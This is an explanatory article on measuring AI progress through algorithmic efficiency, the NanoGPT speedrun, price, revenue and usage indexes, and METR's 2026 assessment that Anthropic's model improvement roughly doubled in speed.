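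Gundlach and colleagues found such a difference between LSTMs and transformers. The transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at one level of error and 29 at a lower level. They extended the curves to the compute developers used in 2023 and estimated a total saving of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and "Chinchilla" scaling, which divides compute more evenly between a larger model and more data, contributed another 3.7. Everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes made up 88% of the total.

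A laboratory could therefore appear to make algorithmic progress without discovering anything, by training the same transformer design with more compute each year. In an example in the paper, such a series of models becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM. Relative to a simpler transformer, the same series is always twice as efficient, so its rate of progress is zero. Both calculations are correct, but they use different reference points.

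The rate also depends on how much compute a developer uses. A 3,360-fold saving over 11 years is 2.1-fold a year, but at 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total saving of only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. If this is right, the claim that "algorithms improve threefold a year" is incomplete without the old method and the amount of compute.

The evidence for scale dependence is suggestive but not strong. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. Better tuning of the LSTMs might also have changed their exponent. *Algorithmic progress in language models* allowed exponents to change over time and found the effect negligible. However, it relied on models that developers happened to have trained, and these rarely show how an old method performs at a new scale. Ho adds that capability kept rising in a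 recent year when training compute grew little. Better data explain that more easily than scale does.

Scale dependence would matter for forecasts in which AI takes over AI research. The usual model multiplies the quality of algorithms by training compute, so making algorithms a hundred times better has the same effect as using a hundred times more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, a sudden leap in algorithms would have little effect on capability until the AI company had built more data centres.

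### Effective compute and what it leaves out

Researchers often combine the two sources of progress into one quantity:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If a company trains with five times as much compute as last year and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 15-fold. The new model should be as capable as one trained with last year's methods and 15 times last year's compute. Effective compute is a ratio scale with a chosen year's methods as the baseline, so it can support claims about the speed of progress.

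However, "15 times last year's compute" describes a training run that nobody carried out. The comparison fails if last year's methods could not have reached the new ability with any amount of compute, as in the bottom row of the imaginary table above. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that algorithmic advances can enable qualitatively new capabilities as well as reduce the compute needed for existing ones. On a graph of effective compute, an advance that enabled such a new capability would have either an infinite value or none.

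Researchers also do much valuable work that doesn't reduce the compute needed for small models. Patel and Han argue that new model designs mainly made very large training runs possible, by stopping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. FlashAttention, a way of organising part of the calculation, makes training faster without changing the number of operations. Researchers who counted FLOP at a fixed, small scale would miss both gains.

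Effective compute also omits the computing power needed to run a model after training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. But those models use much more compute to answer each question, so part of the compute saved in training is used later, when the model runs.

Savings on different abilities also can't be multiplied together. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for translation to a third, and a year later a different method does the same for programming. Each task now needs a third of the compute it did before, not a ninth.

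### Racing to a fixed level

The NanoGPT speedrun, the model-training race that METR also used to test AI agents, removes several of these uncertainties. Under the rules in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, every run uses eight Nvidia H100 chips. Competitors may change almost anything except the data, and must show statistically that their method reaches an average loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of text. At that loss, the model typically assigns a probability of about 3.8% to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word).

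In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported that an AI system from the company Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. The new record is 35 times as fast as the original program. The table shows how the pace of improvement varied.

| Date | Record | Time to halve at the pace since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | – |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes | 2 months |
| July 2025 | about 3 minutes | no progress |
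| October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 8 months |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 7 months |
| June 2026 | 77 seconds | about 20 months |

Both axes have undisputed units, the target stays the same, and nobody has to estimate what the old method would have needed. But the series doesn't measure the rate of AI research progress. METR (2026) classified the 77 records up to March and found that early competitors mostly applied techniques from existing papers and software. Such imported ideas accounted for a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas for a 3-fold one, and ideas invented in the speedrun for only a 1.6-fold one. The steep fall in 2024 therefore mostly shows how quickly volunteers caught up with published research.

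The choice of starting date has an equally large effect. From May 2024 to June 2026, training became about 5.7 times as fast each year. But the first program was a 2024 copy of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach spreads the improvement over the seven years from 2019 and finds that training became 1.6 times as fast each year. His figure is a better estimate of how fast the field's methods improved, because researchers discovered many of the imported techniques during those seven years.

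He also estimated how many floating-point operations (FLOP) each record-setting run used. Almost all the speedup came from using fewer operations, and other changes contributed only about 1.1-fold, so running time has been a good substitute for FLOP. It may become a worse one as runs get shorter, because fixed delays such as loading data take up more of the total time.

The rate is faster when measured in money. Willison (2026) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's calculation that the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. That figure includes the effects of cheaper hardware and better data, which the speedrun holds constant.

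The speedrun model has 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, while leading models have many thousands of times more. Some tricks may work only at this size or for this exact target. In October 2024 the record program was three to four times as fast as the original. When its creators scaled it up to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched GPT-2's score on a test of common sense for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold saving. The two figures come from different tests, but they suggest that much of the gain carried over to the larger model. The developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used Muon, a training method introduced in the speedrun.

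The speedrun can also show how much effort and computing power further progress takes. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students cut 0.6 seconds from the record in May 2026 after dozens of failed experiments. The same month, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported a test of AI agents on a separate track, which counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents did about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 chip-hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

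Results like this are hard to compare with human research, because people publish their successful attempts and rarely record the rest. METR suggests starting agents from an old record and comparing their progress with what people achieved from the same point. The agents may already have read about the later records, so they could succeed by remembering them. Starting from the latest record would reduce that problem, but researchers would then have to wait for people to make the next advance.

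## Can prices, revenue or use serve as the vertical axis?

Prices, revenue and use measure deployment, because better research reaches customers only when a company releases a model and sells it at a price they will pay. Their advantage is that they have familiar units with a true zero.

Measuring value in money also avoids the argument over what capability means. If a law firm would pay up to $300 a month for a new model and $200 for the old one, the upgrade is worth $100 a month to that firm. That value is often what people want to learn from a measure of capability, even though the new model isn't necessarily 50% more capable.

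We can see what customers pay, but not the most they would have paid. If a rival offers an equally good model for $50, the law firm will pay about $50, although the model is as useful to it as before. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He accepts that price can differ from value, but thinks price is more likely to be below value than above it because competition from open-source models is so fierce.

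### The price of a fixed ability

The simplest price index shows, for each date, the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score on a test. The table uses Epoch AI's data on models that scored at least 87% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. GPT-4 Turbo reached that score in 2023.

| Model | Release | Price per million tokens | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | – |
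| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 | 2 times |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | $6.00 | 2.5 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | $3.50 | 4.3 times |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | $0.18 | 83 times |

We can use this price, like the compute needed to reach a fixed score, without assuming that the steps on the test are equal. But its rate of decline depends heavily on where the series ends. The price fell about 8-fold a year up to July 2024, or about 34-fold a year if we include Gemini 2.0 Flash.

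Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI reduced this problem by averaging over many scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by about 47% each quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Their costs account for the number of tokens each model uses as well as the price per token.

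The rate also depends on how new the ability is. When a model first reaches a score, the cost of matching it falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or about 5-fold a year. In single examples, the cost can therefore fall much faster than average. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that OpenAI's o3 reached one score on GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science, at a cost of about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year.

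Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until rivals catch up, though they didn't test this. Suppose a company spends 10 cents on each answer and charges $1 until competitors force the price down to 20 cents. The price has fallen fivefold without any technical progress.

Prices alone rarely show why they fell. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to efficiency improvements, while Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* describes OpenAI's price cuts as a response to competition. Both explanations could be true, and working out how much each contributed would require knowing OpenAI's costs.

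### How statisticians adjust for quality

An index of the cheapest adequate model measures the price paid by a customer who switches whenever a cheaper one appears, which few customers do. Official price indexes have to cover the whole market, including products that are constantly replaced by better ones.

The usual method is a matched-model index, which follows the price of each product from month to month and averages the changes. A new product has no earlier price, so it can't affect the index until its second month. If every company in the table above had kept its price constant, a matched-model index would have shown no change even though the price of that ability fell 83-fold.

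Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models for software in its consumer price index. Earlier research found that this method had understated the fall in microprocessor prices once manufacturers stopped cutting the prices of chips already on sale. Most of the gain in performance for the money came from new chips.

The alternative is a hedonic index, which estimates how much of a product's price is due to its quality. Zhu's version for AI models has the form

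log p = α + βC + δ_t

Here p is a model's price, C is its capability and β is the extra price that goes with each extra unit of capability. The remaining term that matters, δ_t, is the general level of prices in month t after allowing for capability. Between two months,

change in δ = change in average log p − β × change in average C.

Suppose an extra unit of capability doubles the price. If the typical price stays the same while average capability rises by half a unit, the quality-adjusted price falls by 29% (a factor of 2^0.5).

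Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7% a year and the hedonic index by 40% a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 59%. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the hedonic index fell entirely because more capable models entered at similar prices.

The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, largely because of cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. The index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026, but the market may have been between two notable releases, so the difference between the two years doesn't necessarily mean that progress had stopped.

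A deeper weakness of the hedonic method as a measure of progress is that it needs a capability scale with equal intervals, because it multiplies β by a change in capability. Zhu tested how much this mattered by removing six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, because models might have seen their questions in training. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But when Zhu used the capability estimates without adjusting them, the estimated fall in price shrank from 59% to 32% a year.

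The treatment of measurement error that Zhu had chosen in advance shrank it from 40% to 29%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhu doesn't know which treatment is correct. Still, this is a real example of two scales that rank models almost identically but give different speeds. Dollars have equal intervals, but a scale of quality-adjusted dollars is sound only if the measure of quality is sound.

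Zhu's 40% annual fall is also much slower than Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold fall, or 92% a year. Following the cheapest model doesn't explain the whole gap, because in Zhu's data the lowest price for a model above a fixed capability fell by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the capability required. The two studies also cover different periods and use different tests, and Zhu's main index leaves out the number of tokens needed for each answer.

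### Cheaper tokens, longer answers

Customers pay for tokens, but they usually want a finished task:

price of a task = price per token × tokens used.

Reasoning models made it common for a new model to cost less per token but more per task. If the price per token halves but the model writes three times as many tokens before answering, each task costs 50% more.

Zhu also tried to measure the quality-adjusted price of a completed task. The first version of the paper reported a result, but Zhu withdrew it in the November 2026 revision because the data didn't establish it. The table shows the revised estimates, all for periods ending in July 2026.

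| Method | First month | Yearly change in price per task | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months together | April 2025 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| Rolling 7-month windows | September 2025 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| Rolling 13-month windows | March 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

Two of the estimates show a rise and one shows a fall, but all three ranges include no change. The main problem is that nobody had recorded how many tokens the models used over time, so Zhu had to apply counts from a single measurement in July or August 2026 to every earlier month. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be the cheapest at some level of performance, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold fall.

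A graph of task prices must also keep the task the same. Zhu cites *The Price of Progress*, in which Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models got bigger and reasoned for longer.

Redwood Research argues that the cost per task has risen because models now complete longer tasks, not because they have become expensive compared with people. It estimates that leading models complete tasks as long as their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this percentage hasn't risen as models have improved. On this evidence, spending on AI can rise while AI still does the work for less than people would cost. Rising spending would be a bad sign only if it grew faster than the value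 of the tasks.

### Why revenue can speed up by itself

Revenue combines price with the amount sold. Todd calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. By the spring of 2026 it was growing 8-fold a year.

These figures suggest a strong acceleration, but combined revenue can accelerate even if no company's growth rate rises. Suppose one company has revenue of $10 billion that triples every year, while another has $1 billion that grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, only because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year.

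This is close to what happened. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's at about 10-fold. Some of Anthropic's growth may have come from customers who would otherwise have paid OpenAI, and that source of growth is limited, so Todd wanted to see whether Anthropic would keep up its pace once it had most of the market.

Anthropic's growth rate hasn't been steady either. Early in 2026, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's revenue had been growing only 7-fold a year since July 2025, and suggested growth might already be slowing. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic then more than tripled its annualised revenue in the first quarter, a rate that would compound to 81-fold over a year. Neither change is likely to reflect an equally sudden change in research.

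Todd thought the 81-fold rate was unsustainable because there wasn't enough computing power. When a company has sold all its capacity, a better model can't bring in more revenue until the company raises its prices, runs the model more efficiently or gets more chips. The price of renting computing power used to fall by about 30% a year, but Todd found that it rose by 30% in four months. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Part of the difference in their revenue growth could therefore come from how quickly each company expands its capacity, although higher revenue also helps pay for chips.

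Subsidies distort revenue too. A company that charges $20 a month for a service that costs $30 to provide can quickly gain many customers and increase its revenue, but some of those customers would leave if they had to pay the full cost.

Comparing two companies by annualised revenue favours the faster-growing one. Peers explains in *Anthropic’s Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued* that annualised revenue is roughly the last month's revenue multiplied by 12, and complains that investors need proper financial disclosure. For a company growing steadily at 10-fold a year, annualised revenue is about 2.3 times what it earned over the previous twelve months, and for one growing 3.4-fold, it is about 1.6 times.

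Economists would estimate how much AI customers are getting by dividing revenue by a price index. You and Bye report that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, or about 3.1-fold. If prices fell by 7%, as in Zhu's matched-model index, customers received 3.3 times as much AI as a year earlier. The multiple is 5.1 with the hedonic index's 40% fall, and 40 with Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold fall. This is only an illustration, because the price studies don't cover all of OpenAI's products, but it shows that an undisputed revenue figure can support very different claims about deployment.

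### Counting users and what they use

Surveys of use avoid some of the problems with revenue, since a firm counts as a user whether or not it pays full price. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, but it changed the question, so the answers before and after the change don't form one series.

A small change in a survey question's wording can greatly change the measured rate of AI use. Suppose 10% of firms say they use AI to produce goods or services. If the next survey asks about use in any part of the business, 18% might say yes, because the total now includes firms such as a bakery whose owner uses a chatbot to write emails. The graph would jump even though no firm had changed what it did. Statisticians can avoid this by asking both questions for a few months and measuring the difference.

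The share of firms using AI is also a poor measure of how much they use it. A bakery that uses any AI counts the same as a bank that runs thousands of agents. Like a benchmark score, the share must level off as it approaches 100%.

Spending data measure the amount of use better. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside developers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. If that continued for a year, their use would grow 4,096-fold, but as with lines of code, that wouldn't make them 4,096 times as productive. A revenue graph would also miss this use, because OpenAI doesn't sell the work.

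Spending can also show which models people have adopted. Willison (2026) quotes billing data from Ramp, which provides credit cards to 70,000 businesses. In Ramp's data for July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of spending on Anthropic's models and Claude Fable 5 for 8%. Fable 5 had set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in June, but Willison thinks its cost made it less popular. Claude Opus 5 accounted for only 3.5%, mainly because Anthropic didn't release it until 24 July. The model that customers typically used was therefore quite different from the best one available.

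### Three delays

An improvement in research affects the economy only after three delays. The company must release the finished model, customers must adopt it, and they must then change their work enough to produce something more valuable. The lengths of these delays change, so the graphs of research, release, adoption and economic effects can differ in shape as well as timing.

Even the release date can be uncertain. Todd estimates that Claude Mythos represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's version of the ECI and arrived two months after the previous model, or three months after if full release took another month. Anthropic was therefore moving at three times its usual pace by the first date and twice its usual pace by the second.

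A simple formula shows how a changing delay affects the slope. If L is the time between finishing a model and releasing it, the best released model today is the best model the company had L ago. Then

slope of released models = slope of internal models × (1 − change in L per year).

Suppose a company's internal models used to improve by 15 index points a year and now improve by 30. If longer safety checks increase the delay before release, L, from two months to eight over a year, L grows by half a year per year. The company's released models then improve by 30 × (1 − 0.5) = 15 points that year, and the public sees no acceleration. If the company cuts L back to two months over the next six months, its released models improve at a rate of 60 points a year, although research hasn't sped up further.

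Something like the first half of this example may have happened in 2026, when Anthropic had finished models that its customers couldn't yet buy. A pause in training would instead flatten the internal line first, while customers might keep getting better models that the company had already finished.

Withheld models can still affect research, because the company's own staff can use them. Research inside the company might then speed up while deployment outside it slows. A graph of revenue or use by outside customers would then give a false sense of security, because it would show the slower deployment but not the faster research.

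The last delay, from adoption to effect, is the hardest to measure. The studies of software developers found that a large rise in coding activity can bring a much smaller rise in finished software. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work and found that none, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard it expects of employees. Such models may still be useful, but people have to check and finish their work, and firms need time to reorganise around them.

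National statistics may also miss effects that AI has already had. Epoch AI estimates that official figures understate growth in American GDP by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out value created by chip designers that don't own factories, mainly Nvidia. When AI raises output, the timing may have little to do with the latest research. If every laboratory stopped improving its models, output could still accelerate for years as firms learned to use the models they already had.

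## How did METR conclude that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed?

Prices, revenue and use reflect only the models a company sells, and by autumn 2026 Anthropic had finished several models that it hadn't released. From 12 August to 29 October that year, METR studied Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and it published its assessment on 5 November.

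METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. Most of the staff on the project held this view, though they still disagreed about parts of it. They had not expected much acceleration, because new methods get harder to find and much of the progress comes from adding compute. To double its pace, Anthropic would have needed an enormous increase in something else.

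### Eleven weeks inside the company

Anthropic gave METR data on pre-training and reinforcement learning, the two main stages of training, and on the compute each used. METR also interviewed staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for future models, and Anthropic's own analyses of the speedup. This was far more access than METR usually gets. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, for example, METR tested the model remotely over ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

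For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't public, but METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on what Anthropic had removed. Many did, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, though, because much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

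Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

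METR took no payment for the work, but it uses free tokens that AI companies provide for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This is a weaker conflict of interest than a fee, though METR needs companies to keep giving it access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for such work, including that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. A report of rapid progress might attract investors, but this one also drew attention to the risks of that progress, so it's hard to tell whether Anthropic had an incentive to overstate or understate its speed.

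### The AECI and its slope ratio

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to hugobowne's notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI combines scores the same way as the public index but covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic joins these results to Epoch AI's public data, but few scores link the two sets, so AECI values can't be compared directly with values on the public index.

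Outsiders can't recalculate the AECI. Starting with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic has included it in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models, but only as a plot. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by the statistician behind abstatisticalconsulting, therefore uses values read off the image.

With the bend in the trend line at October 2025, METR estimates a slope ratio (the later rate of improvement divided by the earlier one) of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that ratio, Anthropic made as much progress in the year to October 2026 as it would have made in about 23 months at the old rate (18 to 34 months across the interval).

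The interval excludes a steady pace, but it doesn't account for every possible error. The benchmarks may measure the wrong abilities, and fits of this kind can show a bend even when the data is steady. METR based its broader range of 1.3 to 3 on judgement rather than calculation, and the lower end of that range is a better guide to how small the acceleration could be.

### What the unreleased models add

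METR calls the three newest unreleased models Models 2, 3 and 4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that including new unreleased models raised the slope ratio to 1.9, from 1.7 in the system card for another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

A small rise in the ratio can require a large rise in the recent pace. Suppose a company's index used to gain 15.5 points a year, then gained 20 points in the nine months after the bend and 9 in the next three. The ratio would be 1.7 after nine months and 1.9 after the full year. But in the last three months, the index would have risen at a rate of 36 points a year, 2.3 times its old pace.

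This could mean that the acceleration is still growing, or that one or two recent models scored too high. Three models are too few to tell which, and they may not be three separate pieces of evidence. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) points out that on METR's graph, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the new rate, that difference represents about three weeks of progress. Each pair may be two versions of the same underlying model.

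The slope ratio also depends on which models are included and where the line may bend or jump. The table compares several choices.

| Models and method | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, from the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's models, with the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| All developers' models | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's largest models, with a jump at Mythos Preview | 1.63 |
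| The same, but with the slope changing ten weeks after an early Mythos Preview | 1.69 |
| Anthropic's models without the Mythos class | about 2.2 |

The fourth and fifth rows are dprkay's fits. The last row is dprkay's later slope of 34.8 points a year divided by the earlier slope of 15.5. Every choice shows an acceleration, so the evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than the evidence for how much.

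### Why the whole field shows less acceleration

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower ratio of 1.4 across all developers. If Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, its ratio of 1.9 is too high. If its rivals tune their models more to benchmarks, 1.4 could be too low. That would require them to have done most of this tuning before October 2025, making the field's earlier slope artificially steep.

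METR notes that it could also be overestimating the acceleration because there are reasons to think Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. Suppose the field used to gain 20 points a year and Anthropic 15, and both now gain 28. The field has sped up by a factor of 1.4 and Anthropic by nearly 1.9, although they now progress equally fast. The current rate matters more than either ratio for forecasting when AI will reach a given level.

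Epoch AI's public index gives a rough check. Its highest score rose from 142.7 with o1 in December 2024 to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 11 points a year, and then to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 15 points a year. The second rate is also about 1.4 times the first. A trend based on three models is very uncertain, but these scores fit a moderate acceleration of the public frontier better than a doubling.

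### The claim covers well-specified tasks

METR's conclusion applies to tasks with clear instructions and answers that researchers can check. METR says it is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer work. Epoch AI gave a similar warning about the 2024 acceleration, which it found mainly in programming and mathematics.

Anthropic staff told METR that the speedup came mainly from AI assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR's assessment doesn't show that Anthropic's models became useful to customers twice as fast. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that Anthropic hasn't published records of agents' success at real tasks as detailed as OpenAI's. Such records would let outsiders check whether the gains on benchmarks also appeared in the daily work of Anthropic's staff.

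The AECI may also understate the acceleration. METR cites evidence that growth in the AECI has sometimes lagged behind growth in AI's real-world impact, and that some growth rates have recently risen again. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that finding because its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail.

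### Was it just more compute?

The speedup alone doesn't establish its cause. Training compute, the obvious candidate, could cause an acceleration only if its own growth rate increased. Anthropic has been buying much more compute each year, but capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. If compute grows fourfold every year, it adds the same number of index points every year, before and after October 2025.

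In a statement quoted by The Indian Express, METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, and a rough calculation from public figures supports this. On the public index, ten times as much training compute adds about 9.3 points. Anthropic's slope rose by 13.3 points a year, from 15.5 to 28.8. If a point is worth about the same on both indexes, compute would have had to grow by an extra factor of 27 in the year to produce that change. That means growing more than 100-fold instead of about fourfold, which is faster than anyone could build data centres.

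The calculation's weak point is that the 9.3 points come from models that Meta pre-trained at several sizes, and compute spent on reinforcement learning may add more. A company could therefore speed up by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, without increasing its total compute any faster. METR could check for this because it saw compute figures for each stage, but outsiders have to trust that it checked correctly.

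According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. By dprkay's guess, the number of people working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. If that rate hasn't changed, hiring contributes to both slopes and doesn't explain the difference between them, but it could explain part of the difference if Anthropic began hiring much faster in 2025.

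### Where the 80% comes from

METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, which would be 37% of the year's total progress. Anthropic gained 28.8 points, of which 15.5 would have come at the old rate. The other 13.3 points are the acceleration, and 80% of them is 10.6 points.

The published reasons for the guess are thin. METR had ruled out faster growth in compute, and the interviews and surveys suggested that AI was roughly doubling the pace of progress. METR also believes that AI's share has grown over time and that other causes probably played a large part in the first acceleration, in late 2025. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the main reasons. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the full version.

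The growth in Anthropic's code is consistent with this timing. Kwa (2026) gives the amount of code per contributor in three successive quarters, relative to the level before AI. The table converts those figures into speedups using the two simplest formulas from his analysis. The first formula takes a researcher's speedup to be the square root of the increase in code, and the second takes the company's speedup to be the researcher's speedup raised to the power 0.55.

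| Quarter | Code per contributor | Researcher's speedup | Company's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Q2 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

If these figures are roughly right, AI could explain only a modest acceleration at the time of the bend, but most of a doubling by the following summer. The speedup figures are probably too high because AI tends to write longer code, and faster research takes months to show up in a finished model. The pattern makes METR's account more plausible but doesn't confirm the 80%.

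Infobae reports that METR considers the figure very uncertain and that the researchers it interviewed didn't all agree. One, whom METR calls Researcher L, favoured an explanation that didn't involve AI, but Anthropic removed it from the published text, so readers can't judge whether that factor could account for 20% or 70% of the acceleration.

Anthropic could get better evidence by giving a random half of its research teams early access to a new model and comparing how much compute the two groups' methods save.

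### Twelve times the productivity, twice the progress

Anthropic employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort.

In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey of this kind for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Results can also depend on which question is asked. In a separate survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. The two figures can differ because people can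 finish many extra tasks that aren't worth much.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines such claims more strictly. AI would make employees four times as productive if it helped Anthropic as much as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. Employees were reporting a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, but Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that they had reached that standard.

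Both figures can still be true, because research depends on more than labour. Cotra explains in three steps how doubling the speed of progress could require speeding up researchers far more than twofold.

First, capability grows through both training compute and better methods, and AI mainly speeds up the methods. Suppose each contributed half of the old rate of progress. To double the total while compute grows as before, better methods must contribute three times as much. If a is the share of the old progress that came from methods, their contribution must rise by a factor of

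1 + 1/a.

If *a* is two thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

Second, researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and labour alone increases, the output of new methods rises with the square root of labour. To find new methods at two to three times the rate, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast.

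Third, the easiest improvements run out sooner when researchers find them faster. A constant speedup would therefore produce a burst of progress that gradually faded, so the speedup has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, researchers may need to be about ten times as fast, but she stresses that the true number could be much higher or lower.

Ten is close to the staff's twelve, but the match only weakly supports the polls. Under Kwa's shorter formula, researchers need to be only 3.5 times as fast for overall progress to double. If they were 12 times as fast, the same formula would make progress almost four times as fast, about double METR's estimate. The doubling could mean either that the employees are right and bottlenecks absorb most of the gain, or that they exaggerate by a factor of three and the bottlenecks are milder.

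### A jump to a bigger kind of model

A reasonable interpretation is that Anthropic made one large jump instead of speeding up. Mythos Preview was the first model in a new class above Opus. Anthropic had fitted a straight line with a slope of 13.6 points a year to its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at that rate, while the later but smaller Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it.

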